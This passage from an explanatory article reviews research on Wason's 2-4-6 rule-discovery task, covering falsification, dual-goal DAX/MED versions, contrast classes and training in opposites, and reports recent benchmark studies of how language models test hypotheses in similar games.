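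About 60 per cent of the time, groups protected their hypothesis by dismissing a contrary result as an error. About 40 per cent of the time, they recognised that there was no error, but had repeated so many tests to check this that they did not examine their hypotheses properly. The few successful groups both looked for contrary results and repeated the tests that produced them.

Some of this doubt was reasonable. If one answer in five is wrong, a yes to 2-4-7 favours "increasing" over "increasing by 2" by only four to one, which may not be enough to overturn a strongly held hypothesis. Penner and Klahr (1996) point out in *When to trust the data* that people evaluating evidence that may contain errors also have to decide when to trust it. The groups went wrong by dismissing the result without repeating the test, or by repeating tests until they had no time for anything else.

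Gorman (1989), in *Error, Falsification and Scientific Inference*, examined the effects of such doubts in four experiments with individuals on versions of the 2-4-6 task. In the first two, people who thought that some answers might be wrong proposed more triples than a control group, and in the second they also repeated the same triple more often. The third experiment limited the number of tests and used a rule in which the answer to one test depended on earlier ones. Under these conditions, the possibility of error alone made people less likely to find the rule. In the fourth, a group that received wrong answers 20 per cent of the time took longer, repeated more tests and succeeded less often than the others. Repeating a test can protect people from false answers, but it uses up tests they could have used to try a new idea.

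### Simulated research

The 2-4-6 task is so simple that one good counterexample can transform a person's view of it. Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney wanted to study a problem more like real research, so they built small artificial worlds on a computer screen. Gorman describes the first one, from 1977, in which the screen showed triangles, squares and discs, some fully lit and some half-lit. Participants fired particles among these figures to find out what governed the particles' motion. A particle stopped when it came within four centimetres of the centre of a half-lit figure. But in the first two displays, every triangle was either half-lit or close to a half-lit figure, so triangles seemed to stop particles.

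The 45 students received instructions to confirm, disconfirm or simply test their ideas, but the instructions had no effect on who found the rule. Success depended on the first hypothesis. Students who thought of brightness straight away usually succeeded. The 20 who first thought the triangles were responsible chose displays that fitted that idea more than 70 per cent of the time. Eleven of them still saw evidence that refuted it, and ten of those eleven found the right rule, compared with four of the other nine. These students could use refuting evidence when they had it, although the eleven may also have been better at the task to begin with.

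In 1978 the same researchers reported a less encouraging result from a richer world, with 27 objects spread over nine screens. Invisible boundaries around two thirds of the objects deflected the particles. Half of the participants had received extensive instruction in strong inference and the logic of falsification, but most people still tried to confirm their ideas. Only a few readily gave up a hypothesis when a result contradicted it, and those few ended up further from discovering the laws than when they had started.

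Garavan and colleagues later built a larger version with 55 objects and tested 20 undergraduates in science, mathematics and computing. Ten learned to generate several hypotheses and try to disprove each one. They practised on the 2-4-6 task, and the program kept prompting them to use the method during their two hours in the artificial world. The other ten received instructions of similar length that mentioned neither alternatives nor falsification.

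| Measure | Control group | Falsification group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for a written account of the rules (maximum 25) | 9.25 | 3.35 |
| Particle paths judged correctly, out of 15 | 9.85 | 6.50 |
| Rules found, in total (10 people, eight rules each) | 27 | 8 |

The falsification group did worse on every measure, and the difference in the combined score was statistically significant despite the small sample. Its members had apparently understood the advice and reported following it nearly all the time. The instructions told them both to consider several hypotheses and to try to refute them, so the experiment cannot show which advice did more harm.

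Garavan and colleagues suggest three reasons, based on watching participants and listening to them think aloud. Designing a refutation takes more mental effort than testing an idea. Some participants seemed to treat refuting hypotheses as the goal and lost sight of understanding the artificial world. And some gave up good ideas too soon. One man suspected, correctly, that something invisible surrounded a white rectangle. To disprove this, he fired a particle through the rectangle from a point inside the invisible boundary, but the boundary deflected only particles that came from outside. After two more shots, one through a grey object (which had no boundary), he dropped the idea. His results did contradict a simple version of it, but he needed to refine the idea and knew too little to see how.

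### Confirm early, disconfirm late

Results like these led Mynatt and colleagues to suggest that disconfirmation may be especially harmful at the start of a complex problem. Tweney later restated this as a rule of thumb to seek confirmation early and disconfirmation late. "Early" and "late" refer to how much a person knows about the problem, which usually grows with the time spent on it.

The argument is that a first hypothesis in an unfamiliar field is likely to be wrong in some detail even when its central idea is right, so almost any serious attempt to disprove it will succeed. The person then can't tell whether to repair the hypothesis or discard it. Looking for cases where it works shows which parts are worth keeping and provides observations that any later hypothesis must explain. Mynatt and colleagues doubted that people could find regularities without some theory, even an incorrect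 one, or while also inventing alternatives to it. Once a hypothesis has succeeded repeatedly, further successes add little, and the person knows enough to recognise an important exception.

In a related study reported in 1993, Yaakov Kareev and Nira Halberstadt asked people to rate the usefulness of triples from imaginary participants in the 2-4-6 task. People who did not know the target rule gave positive tests the highest ratings. Those who knew it preferred refutations, especially negative tests that got a yes. Such a test refutes the hypothesis and also supplies a new example of the target rule. Kareev and Halberstadt suggested that collecting positive examples might be the main aim early in a scientific project.

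Garavan and colleagues also find support in Kevin Dunbar's 1993 experiments on a simulated genetics problem. Participants had learned about genes that switch other genes on, but had to discover that some genes inhibit others. In the first experiment, 13 of 20 still believed in activation at the end. In the second, Dunbar added a real activation mechanism, which made participants more likely to discover the inhibition. He argued that once people's first expectation has come true, they are free to set a new goal of explaining the results that don't fit.

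Direct tests of the advice have been less favourable. Tweney's second experiment on the 2-4-6 task introduced disconfirmation only after people had a well-supported hypothesis, much as the advice recommends, but this did not help them. In the card game, groups given the combined instruction solved fewer rules than groups that tried to disconfirm throughout, although with eight groups of each kind the difference could easily be due to chance. Garavan and colleagues tried to put half of their participants in a late stage from the start by giving them a large map with the results of 25 earlier experiments. The map had no effect, apparently because people became absorbed in their own experiments and stopped looking at it.

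The advice may suit complex problems better. In the 2-4-6 task, a hypothesis that fits the evidence comes to mind within seconds, and a few positive tests are enough to establish it, so the early stage takes little work. In the artificial world, people could spend two hours without reaching the late stage.

### Judging a hypothesis and having to invent one

Farris and Revlin thought that people's strategy for testing a hypothesis depended on whether they also had to produce it. They compared the 2-4-6 task with a task in which students only had to assess hypotheses. Tschirgi had used a task of this kind in a 1980 study, with stories in which a character tests whether one of three variables was important for some event. Farris and Revlin found that students consistently used disconfirmation when they only had to assess a hypothesis, but switched to a counterfactual strategy when they also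 had to generate it, supposing it false and testing a rival.

To detect this strategy, Farris and Revlin checked whether each new hypothesis was compatible with the previous ones. Earlier researchers had only compared the triples with the hypotheses. In a third experiment, Farris and Revlin found that the choice of strategy also varied with how desirable the possible outcomes were.

The counterfactual strategy probably does not describe most people in Wason's task. If his unsuccessful students had been supposing their real hypotheses false, the reasons they wrote down would have been rival hypotheses that they did not believe. But most of them later announced some version of the first reason they wrote. Someone who moves between opposing hypotheses should also propose triples that break earlier reasons, and most of these students never did.

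How much counterfactual reasoning helps also depends on which rival rule a person considers. Someone who replaces "increasing by 2" with "decreasing by 2" will propose 6-4-2, be told that it doesn't fit and keep the original rule. The rival "increasing by any amount" would have led to a much better test. This may be why assessing a hypothesis looks easier. Stories like Tschirgi's already include other variables as possible explanations, whereas in the 2-4-6 task the student has to think of the alternatives.

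### Somebody else's hypothesis

People might also find it easier to look for counterexamples to a hypothesis when it isn't their own. Cowley and Byrne had found that people readily produce counterexamples to a rule they know is wrong. In a second experiment, they asked 32 people to test "even numbers ascending in twos" without telling them the target rule. They told half that the hypothesis was Peter's, the imaginary participant, and the other half that it was their own.

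When people tested Peter's hypothesis, 32 per cent of their tests were negative tests that they expected to get a yes, compared with 7 per cent when people tested their own, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Ten of the 16 people who tested Peter's hypothesis ended up rejecting it, compared with four of the 16 who tested the same hypothesis as their own, and this difference was statistically reliable. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

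If the effect is real, being told that the hypothesis was theirs was apparently enough to produce it, even though nobody in the experiment had invented the hypothesis or spent time defending it. But people told that the hypothesis was Peter's may also have wondered what else the rule might be, while those told it was "your hypothesis" may have thought they were meant to accept it for the moment. The result could therefore reflect how people understood the task as well as attachment to an idea.

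### Working with other people

In Gorman's first card-game experiment, some groups of four discussed their guesses, while in others each member worked silently but could see every card played. The groups that talked solved 79 per cent of the rules, and the individuals who worked silently solved 33 per cent.

Much of this advantage came from having four chances to find the answer. When Gorman compared the talking groups with whichever silent player did best on each rule, he found no reliable difference in success, and the talking groups took longer (about 584 seconds per solved rule, against 435). On the hardest rule, 16 per cent of the silent players succeeded. If four such people worked independently, at least one would solve it about half the time, which is not far from the talking groups' 60 per cent.

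Discussion could even remove the variety of ideas that makes a group useful. One group, trying to discover the rule that odd and even cards must alternate, deliberately played the sequence 4, king, 6, 7, 8, 7, 4 twice to see whether the exact order mattered. A king counts as 13, so the sequence alternates between even and odd and was bound to succeed again. Gorman noted that in a silent group, another player with a different idea would probably have broken the sequence.

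*Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* (1989), a University of Maine dissertation, describes two experiments with a similar card task. In the first, some participants were told to disconfirm their hypotheses, some to generate several hypotheses, and some to do both. Others worked with a "kibitzer", a partner who tried to disprove their hypotheses. People told only to disconfirm played fewer confirming cards than a control group but did not discover significantly more rules. People told only to generate several hypotheses did not improve on either measure. Only two groups discovered significantly more rules than the control group: people given both instructions and people who worked with a kibitzer.

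In the second experiment everyone had a partner, so the mere presence of another person could not explain the results. This time the disconfirming instruction helped about as much as a kibitzer, and combining the two did not reliably help more. In both experiments, having a kibitzer more than doubled the rate at which people discovered rules. Later analysis suggested that kibitzers played more informative cards and perhaps made their partners less confident.

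The kibitzer can supply a test that comes from a different idea of the rule, which an instruction to disconfirm cannot. People who follow the instruction may propose more negative tests, and these can be enough to expose the mistake when their hypothesis is too narrow and the answers are reliable. But they still need another hypothesis to work out which negative test is worth making and what to believe after a refutation. Telling them to think of alternatives does not reliably produce good ones, as Tweney's third experiment showed. In his fourth, participants had to find two complementary rules. They succeeded far more often, although they made fewer disconfirming tests than the people he had told to disconfirm.

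## Asking for two rules, contrasts and opposites

In his fourth experiment, Tweney asked participants to discover two rules, DAX and MED, and told them at the start that 2-4-6 was a DAX triple. They proposed triples as usual, but the experimenter answered "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. DAX was Wason's rule, any three increasing numbers, and MED covered every other triple. This dual-goal version is the most reliable known way to help people solve the 2-4-6 task. In the standard version, about 20 per cent of people get the rule right at their first announcement. Gale and Ball report that rates of over 60 per cent are common when people look for two rules.

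The two versions are logically identical because "MED" carries the same information as "no". Researchers normally score only the DAX rule, so people don't get an extra chance to be right. According to *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023), Tweney and his colleagues thought that people in the standard task might treat a "no" as a mere mistake and learn little from it. The size of the improvement puzzled them, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

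### How looking for MED tests DAX

The simplest explanation is that people keep their habit of positive testing but apply it to two hypotheses. The table follows an imaginary participant who always proposes a triple that should fit one of the two rules.

| DAX hypothesis | MED hypothesis | Triple | Expected answer | Actual answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| increasing by 2 | none yet | 8-10-12 | DAX | DAX | survives |
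| increasing by 2 | increasing by some other equal step | 1-4-7 | MED | DAX | both refuted |
| increasing in equal steps | increasing in unequal steps | 1-4-9 | MED | DAX | both refuted |
| increasing | not increasing | 9-4-1 | MED | MED | both survive |

The triple 1-4-7 is both a positive test of the MED hypothesis and a negative test of the DAX hypothesis. The participant proposes it to learn about MED, not to disprove "increasing by 2" as the DAX rule. But the unexpected answer, that the triple is DAX, refutes that rule and gives the participant a new example from which to form a better rule.

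The second rule also gives people a reason to keep testing. Someone who gets three yeses in the standard task has an answer ready to announce, but someone who gets three DAX answers in the dual-goal version has not yet seen a MED triple and can hardly say what the MED rule is.

But the explanation depends on which MED hypothesis a person forms. Someone who guesses that MED means "decreasing numbers" will propose triples such as 6-4-2 and hear "MED" each time, because all decreasing triples are MED. This guess is also too narrow, since it covers only 1,140 of the 6,860 MED triples that can be made with numbers from 1 to 20. Testing it will never refute "increasing by 2", so if the explanation is right, decreasing triples should be of little use, but in the experiments they are the best predictor of success.

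### Labels, quantity and complementary rules

Evans proposed in 1989 that people think more readily about information with a positive label. "MED" sounds like a category in its own right, while "does not fit" only describes a failure. Gale and Ball (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, tested this idea by asking some people for the DAX and MED rules and others for the rules behind triples that "fit" and triples that "do not fit". Both groups did better than people who looked for one rule, so the improvement does not require a positive label.

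In 1993 Wharton, Cheng and Wickens compared two other explanations. One was that people in the dual-goal version might succeed simply because they usually propose more triples and so have more information. But when they made people in the standard task test more triples before their first announcement, those people did no better. Klayman and Ha had found in 1989 that more people guessed the rule correctly after 12 triples than after six, and more again after 18, so extra triples do seem to help somewhat. They cannot be the whole explanation, because people in the dual-goal version still did better when Frédéric Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues held the number of triples constant in 1995, and again when Gale and Ball did so in *Facilitated Rule Discovery in Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (2003).

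Wharton and colleagues favoured the explanation in the table, which they called goal complementarity. In their experiment, looking for two rules helped only people who knew that every triple had to fit one rule or the other. Later results contradict this. Vallee-Tourangeau and New report that one group in the 1995 study was told a triple could be DAX, MED or neither, and benefited just as much. Gale and Ball also used non-complementary rules in their 2003 experiment and found a large improvement.

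These results do not rule out the mechanism in the table. If 1-4-7 is DAX, "increasing by 2" cannot be the DAX rule, whether or not there is a third category. Knowing that the rules are complementary matters only when a person chooses what to test, because it implies that anything outside DAX must be MED. People may assume that two rules with paired names are opposites, even after hearing that some triples might be neither. This is a conjecture, but it could reconcile the later results with those of Wharton and colleagues.

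The 1995 study suggested that success depended on the variety of triples people tested. It counted triples that increased in unequal steps, and it sorted those that broke the target rule into eight types, such as "all three equal" or "down and then up". People in the dual-goal version produced more triples with unequal steps and more of the eight types. Gale and Ball object that this describes what successful people do without explaining why two goals lead them to do it. Vallee-Tourangeau and New's explanation is that people who have to learn about MED value finding MED triples, which in the standard task are just wrong answers.

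### Why 6-4-2 helps

In their 2006 experiment, Gale and Ball found that people in the dual-goal version were much more likely to propose at least one descending triple, and that doing so statistically accounted for the link between the instructions and success. They explained this with the idea of a contrast class, which Oaksford had developed with Keith Stenning. A contrast class contains the alternatives that come to mind, which are only a small part of what is logically possible. For example, if someone says that John is not drinking coffee, listeners imagine him drinking tea or hot chocolate, not whisky. Similarly, 6-4-2 may lead people to think of DAX and MED as "ascending" and "descending", and so to notice the one feature of 2-4-6 that matters.

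Gale and Ball's 2005 experiments tested this by giving people a MED example at the start along with the usual DAX one. The participants, students at the University of Derby, each proposed ten triples and then had one guess at the two rules.

| MED example | People | Found the DAX rule | How the example differs from 2-4-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-4-2 | 23 | 17 (74%) | descending |
| 9-8-1 | 22 | 8 (36%) | descending, unequal steps, not all even |
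| 4-4-4 | 20 | 4 (20%) | all three numbers the same |

The group that saw 4-4-4 did no better than people usually do in the standard task, although it had the full dual-goal instructions and as many triples as the other groups. Some of its members announced that DAX meant "three different numbers", the contrast that 4-4-4 suggests. The benefit of asking for two rules therefore seems to depend on whether it leads people to a useful contrast.

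The triple 6-4-2 also works like a well-controlled experiment. It contains the same numbers as 2-4-6, still two apart, so only their order can explain the different answer. A person who learns that 9-8-1 is MED cannot tell whether the order, the unequal steps or the odd numbers are responsible.

Gale and Ball (2012), in *Contrast class cues and performance facilitation in a hypothesis-testing task*, repeated the comparison between helpful and unhelpful examples and added an experiment to check whether 6-4-2 gives the rule away. They concluded that people who saw 6-4-2 did not know the rule from the outset and still had to test hypotheses.

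The evidence about the triples that people proposed themselves is weaker. In the 2005 comparison of 6-4-2 and 4-4-4, 21 of the 33 people who proposed a descending triple found the rule, and none of the ten others did. But all 23 people who had seen 6-4-2 proposed one, so this difference partly reflects the difference in success between the two groups. Among the 20 who had seen 4-4-4, four of the ten who proposed a descending triple found the rule and none of the other ten did, which could be due to chance. And people may propose a descending triple because they already suspect that order matters.

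In the same data, the successful people proposed more descending triples than the unsuccessful (an average of 3.81 against 1.36), but about the same number that increased in unequal steps (0.71 against 0.64). Only a triple of the second kind, such as 1-4-9, can refute "increasing in equal steps". An average of 0.71 across the 21 successful people means 15 such triples in total, so at least six of them never proposed one and announced the right rule without having eliminated a narrower rule that fitted all their evidence.

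At least for these people, the contrast led to a better guess rather than a better test. If the target rule had been "increasing in equal steps", the same contrast would probably have led them to announce a rule that was too broad.

### The iterative counterfactual model

Gale and Ball base their explanation on a model of how people invent hypotheses as they go along. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *Another look at eliminative and enumerative behaviour in a conceptual task*, developed it from Farris and Revlin's idea that people temporarily suppose their hypothesis false and test a rival. In the iterative counterfactual model, people do this repeatedly, changing one property at a time:

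1. The person starts with a hypothesis that includes the salient properties of 2-4-6, such as "even numbers increasing by 2".
2. They change one property to form a rival, such as "odd numbers increasing by 2".
3. They propose a triple that fits the rival, such as 3-5-7.
4. If the answer is yes, neither rule can be right as it stands. The person forms a new hypothesis from the properties that all the accepted triples share, which here gives "increasing by 2".
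5. They change another property, for example to "decreasing by 2", and propose 6-4-2. The answer is no, so they keep "increasing" and can vary the size of the steps next.
6. They stop when they are satisfied with the current hypothesis, and announce it.

Each test is a positive test of the rival, so a person can follow the procedure without deliberately looking for triples that should fail. Oaksford and Chater argue that this resolves a paradox by showing how people can succeed at the task with a strategy that looks irrational. They also think the positive test strategy is an incomplete account because it does not explain where new hypotheses come from.

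The model assumes that people find a rival by looking for the opposite of their hypothesis along one dimension, much as listeners replace coffee with tea. This rival is not the hypothesis's logical complement. In the first round, for example, the triple 1-2-3 is neither all even nor all odd, so it fits neither rule. Branchini and colleagues quote a footnote in which Oaksford and Chater concede that "number theoretic opposite" might be a better term.

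Gale and Ball add to the fifth step of the original model, in which the person learns from the "no" to 6-4-2 only to keep "increasing". Gale and Ball suggest that when the answer is "MED", the person notices that DAX and MED lie at opposite ends of one dimension and concludes that the rules are about that dimension. The person may then drop "by 2" without testing it, which would explain why some successful people never proposed a triple with unequal steps.

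The model explains success better than failure. It predicts that someone who continued the procedure long enough would change the size of the steps and find the rule. But most people in the standard task announce a rule well before then, and the model does not specify what satisfies them. Many of Wason's unsuccessful students never proposed a triple that conflicted with a reason they had given earlier, so they do not seem to have begun the procedure. In the dual-goal version, everyone has to think about a second rule, which may prompt them to start it. Gale and Ball accept that the model needs more work, and say that researchers will have to record people's hypotheses and triples moment by moment.

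### Drawing the triples

Seeing the triples in a different form can also lead people away from narrow rules. In *Interactive Graphical Representations Support the Formulation of Sound Hypotheses*, Vallée-Tourangeau and Payton (2006) had 56 students type triples of numbers from 0 to 18 into a spreadsheet and write a hypothesis before each one. For half the students, the spreadsheet plotted each triple as a line while they typed it.

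| | With plots (28 people) | Without plots (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the first announcement | 11 (39%) | 4 (14%) |
| Right at any announcement | 21 (75%) | 13 (46%) |
| Hypotheses with a specific formula, before the first announcement | 64% | 84% |
| Triples tested before the first announcement | 6.7 | 5.8 |

A "specific formula" means one such as "the gap is 2", as opposed to "increasing sequence". The plots had a clearer effect on people's ideas about the rule than on the triples they tested. Before the first announcement, the two groups did not differ reliably in the number or variety of their triples. In another experiment by the same researchers, in which students did not write down hypotheses, 44 per cent succeeded with plots and 21 per cent without. The students with plots tested more triples in that experiment, and more types of triple that broke the rule. They did not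 test reliably more descending triples, so testing one is evidently not the only way to discover that order matters.

Vallée-Tourangeau and Payton also describe an earlier study that limited the numbers to 1 to 6 and let some people make triples with three dice. Of those with dice, 66 per cent found the rule, compared with 21 per cent of those without. The dice users also produced more triples and more varied ones. Turning a die or swapping two of them creates a new triple with little thought, and a swap turns an increasing triple into one that breaks the rule.

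### Making a "no" worth having

In the experiment with rats and elephant calves, described earlier, twice as many students found the rule when a no was good news, meaning that a calf had survived. These students also tried more types of triples that got a no, an average of 3.68 compared with 2.16 in the rat group. Vallee-Tourangeau and New see the dual-goal version as a milder case of the same effect, in which a MED triple is worth finding because it helps with the second rule.

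They also question whether the rat group really failed. If a health official knows that combinations "increasing by 2" always kill rats, further experiments would only delay the extermination. The same rule is dangerous for someone who wants to spare the calves, because it leaves out many other lethal combinations. The students had explicit instructions to discover the general rule in both stories, so the rat group's answers were still wrong. Still, the comparison suggests that people stop at a sufficient rule partly because it is often all they need. *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task* likewise concludes that people are willing to produce triples that get a "no", and understand what these imply, when this serves their goal.

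### Training people to think in opposites

Stories and examples work only for the problem they come with. Branchini and colleagues tried a general procedure. In their 2023 experiment, 60 people first saw three shapes that fitted an unknown rule. They learned to list the properties the shapes had in common, such as straight sides, and to test the opposite of each one. If three shapes with curved sides still fitted, straight sides did not matter, and they could move on to the next property. The experimenter then asked them to use this method on the standard 2-4-6 task. Another 60 people did the task without training. People in both groups could announce up to three rules.

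A person applying the method to 2-4-6 would replace the even numbers with odd ones (3-5-7, yes), the equal steps with unequal ones (2-4-7, yes) and the ascending order with a descending one (6-4-2, no). Only the order matters, so the rule is "increasing". The method is close to the iterative counterfactual model, except that the person follows an explicit procedure.

Within three announcements, 47 of the 60 trained people (78 per cent) found the rule, compared with 22 of the 60 untrained people (37 per cent). At the first announcement, 27 trained people and three untrained people were correct. The untrained group's first-announcement success rate of 5 per cent is far below the usual 20 per cent, which makes the training look more effective on this measure than it might be elsewhere. In the trained group, 95 per cent proposed a descending triple at least once, compared with 60 per cent of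 the untrained group. The trained people who found the rule took longer to do so.

The training also drew people's attention to the separate properties of 2-4-6, which might have helped by itself. Branchini and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study with a third group of 60 people, who learned to list the properties and then use each one to make a triple. Only 38 per cent of this group found the rule, so listing properties is not enough. However, telling people to make triples from the properties of 2-4-6 amounts to telling them to use positive tests. A fairer comparison group would have listed the properties and then tested triples of their own choice.

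The other two groups in the 2025 study had success rates of 78 and 37 per cent, exactly the same as in 2023. It is unclear whether the later study tested new people in these groups, so it should not count as an independent replication.

In the 2025 results, trained people proposed fewer triples per announcement than untrained people, but they repeated the same idea less often and tried descending triples earlier. They did not propose more triples with unequal steps, which can refute "increasing in equal steps". As in Gale and Ball's experiment, people did better because they recognised that order mattered, not because they made more of these tests.

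### Asking about "only", and what carries over

People may avoid negative tests in the 2-4-6 task because the question does not make clear that such tests are needed. López, Smith and Spellman (1999), in *Hypothesis Testing*, told participants that dogs have a gland called merocrine and asked what they would examine to make sure that all mammals, or only mammals, have it. The choices included a wolf, a bull and a crocodile. For "all", a bull is a better test than a wolf because it is less like a dog. For "only", the crocodile is the useful test because a crocodile with the gland would refute the claim.

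In three experiments, people chose the right negative tests for "only" as often as they chose varied positive tests for "all". López and colleagues call the "only" version a hypothesis limitation task, because the aim is to find the limits of a property. In the 2-4-6 task, the corresponding question is whether only triples that go up by two fit the rule. People need to ask this question to discover the rule, but Wason's instructions do not state it.

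The limitation task, the dual-goal version, the elephant story and the training in opposites all give people a reason other than doubt to look beyond their current idea. They look for a crocodile, a MED triple, a surviving calf or an opposite. This is easier than following an instruction to disconfirm, which doesn't tell people where a counterexample might be. Plots and dice do not give people such a reason, but they make other properties of a triple easier to see or change.

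Some evidence suggests that the dual-goal version also helps people search for exceptions when the target rule is changed. Vallee-Tourangeau and New note that in Gorman, Stafford and Gorman's experiment with the rule "the three numbers must be different", people with two goals also proposed more triples, and a larger share of them were MED. Telling people to disconfirm had failed with this rule because so few triples break it, but people who have to describe MED must look for those triples.

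There is much less evidence that people carry a better method from one problem to another. López and colleagues found that people who did the limitation task first used more negative tests in a later task similar to Wason's. This is the most direct evidence of carry-over, but people evaluated rules in the later task, so the finding does not show that they would have discovered more rules.

Training in opposites has helped with spatial puzzles as well as the 2-4-6 task. Branchini and colleagues report that explicit training worked better on the puzzles than a hint to list properties and their opposites, apparently because people needed to understand why opposites might be useful. But the researchers trained people separately for each kind of problem. In the 2-4-6 experiments, people had learned the method on shapes minutes earlier and were told to apply it to the numbers. The researchers did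 not test whether people would think of using it on a new problem without a reminder.

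## Language models given the same kind of task

A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, can take the place of the student in Wason's task. Researchers can have it write out its current rule before every test, so they don't have to infer the rule from written reasons, as Wason did. Since 2024, several groups have run such games to find out whether models favour positive tests as people do, and whether the remedies that help people also help models.

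### Choosing tests and drawing conclusions

Language models did badly on this kind of task in 2024. *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 50 hidden rules about three numbers. The models were given no starting triple, and they could test up to 30 triples before making their only guess at each rule. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 of the 50 rules (28 per cent).

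One of the printed games closely resembles Wason's records. The target rule was that no number is larger than the one before it. OpenAI's o1-preview got a yes to 1-1-1 and 2-2-2, tested three more triples of equal numbers, and announced that all three numbers must be equal, with 21 tests unused. Banatt and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But the model had also tried 1-1-2 and 1-2-3, which are negative tests of "all equal". Both got a no because they go up. The model never tested a descending triple such as 3-2-1, which would have refuted its hypothesis.

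A second experiment separated choosing tests from drawing conclusions. The researchers gave each model the triples and answers that another model had collected, and asked for the rule straight away. OpenAI's o1-mini had found 13 rules in the full game, but it found 19 when given the tests that chatgpt-4o-latest had chosen. chatgpt-4o-latest itself had found only 11. A success rate alone therefore does not show whether a model failed because it chose poor tests or because it drew poor conclusions from good ones.

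### Eleven models and 45 rounds

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) went back to giving the model a starting triple. Each triple fitted four rules, and each rule was the target in a separate game. For example, 97-67-37 fits "all prime", "never increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". With 16 rules and five triples for each, every model played 80 games under each set of instructions. In each of a game's 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess at the rule, tested a triple and was told whether it fitted the target rule.

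Six of the eleven models wrote out long reasoning before each answer: Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and three sizes of Qwen3. The other five answered directly. They were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the same three Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, so there were eight distinct models in total.

A game counted as a success if the model stated the right rule in any round, even if it later dropped that rule. The model received no penalty or feedback for wrong statements and could not end the game early. The study therefore does not measure premature announcement, the mistake that most of Wason's students made.

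Jhaveri and colleagues measure confirmation bias with a ratio taken from Wason, the number of incompatible tests divided by the number of compatible tests. They compare each triple only with the rule the model has just stated, so their ratio is the number of negative tests divided by the number of positive tests, and it measures the positive test strategy. Wason also compared each triple with earlier reasons. The first student whose record he printed kept changing her idea and testing the new one, and she would have scored zero on the newer measure if she had stated each idea before testing it. The figures for models are therefore not comparable with those for Wason's students.

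With ordinary instructions, success rates ranged from 6 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven models made more positive than negative tests, and the share of negative tests ranged from 12 to 42 per cent. Some models seem to have learned nothing from testing. GPT-4o, for example, found the rule in nine of its 80 games, and in all nine it had stated the rule before its first test.

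### What the human remedies did

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two sets of instructions adapted from research on people. One was the dual-goal version, with DAX and MED. In the other, based on training in opposites, they told the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. They also told it to test triples that "both confirm and contradict your current idea", so this prompt combined thinking in opposites with a plain instruction to disconfirm. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, 78 per cent with each prompt.

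| Average success | Ordinary instructions | Dual-goal | Think in opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models that reason at length | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Five models that answer at once | 19% | 13% | 25% |
| All eleven | 32% | 37% | 41% |

The study's headline result, a rise from 42 to 56 per cent, is the average of the two prompts for the six models that reason at length. Over all eleven models, the rise is from 32 to 39 per cent.

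The dual-goal prompt made the models that answer at once perform worse. The largest Qwen3 model without reasoning fell from 26 successes to eight. Part of the decline came before any testing, as its first statement was right in only eight games, compared with 18 under the ordinary instructions. Writing two rules in a fixed format may have been too much for a model that produces about 15 tokens (words or fragments of words) per turn.

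Among the models that reason at length, the effect of the dual-goal prompt depended on the type of rule. It raised average success from 14 to 72 per cent on rules about signs, such as "all negative", while thinking in opposites raised it only to 26. On rules about properties such as being prime, the dual-goal prompt lowered success from 65 to 57 per cent. Gale and Ball's explanation for people would fit this pattern, since asking what MED is may bring "positive" to mind as the contrast to "negative", but "prime" has no such obvious opposite. These results don't include a test of that explanation on models.

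### Training the habit into a model

The think-in-opposites prompt has to be included every time, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train a model to test this way without it. They had a Qwen3 model play 1,600 games with the prompt, then trained it further to produce the same tests and reasoning when given only the ordinary instructions. They evaluated it on different rules.

The 32-billion-parameter model (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 41 to 64 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 21 to 35 per cent, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. The smaller model reached 59 per cent when it learned from the larger model's games. But it reached 44 per cent by copying the larger model's tests under ordinary instructions, so much of that gain came from learning from a better model.

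The researchers then gave the trained models a different task, based on experiments with children. The model is given four or eight objects, some of which are "blickets", and a machine that lights up according to a rule, such as when at least one blicket is on it. The model has to find the blickets and the rule by placing objects on the machine. The large model improved from 57 to 77 per cent after training on number triples. The small one went from 32 to 34 per cent, which could easily be chance.

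On two sets of competition mathematics problems, where a model could retry five times after a wrong answer, the small model improved from 33 to 60 per cent on one set and from 30 to 40 per cent on the other. The large model's gains were not reliable. Some benefit carried over in each case, whereas research on people has not shown this for discovering new rules. It is hard to tell whether the models had acquired a habit of falsification, because a model that has learned to try something different after a failure would also do better at retrying mathematics problems.

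### Words in place of numbers

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses words instead of numbers, partly because the 2-4-6 task very likely appears in models' training text. A game starts with three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, and the hidden rule is a category such as "animal". The researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, to draw the items from a smaller category within the target, in this case "vertebrate" within "animal". This makes the first guess likely to be too narrow, as in Wason's task. In each of up to 20 turns, the model either tests three new items, stating its hypothesis and its reason, or guesses the rule, and a wrong guess does not end the game.

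Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the category in 75 of them, GPT-OSS-120B in 68 and GLM-5 in 58. DeepSeek-V3.1 found it in 41, the best result among models that do not reason at length. The others were GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5-Nano, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5, Llama-4-Maverick and Mistral-Small-24B. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano came last with 12.

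Here "confirmation bias" is measured as the share of positive tests. This share was 27 per cent for GPT-5.2-Chat and between 66 and 82 per cent for the models that do not reason at length. Across the twelve models, those with a higher share tended to be less successful (rank correlation −0.78).

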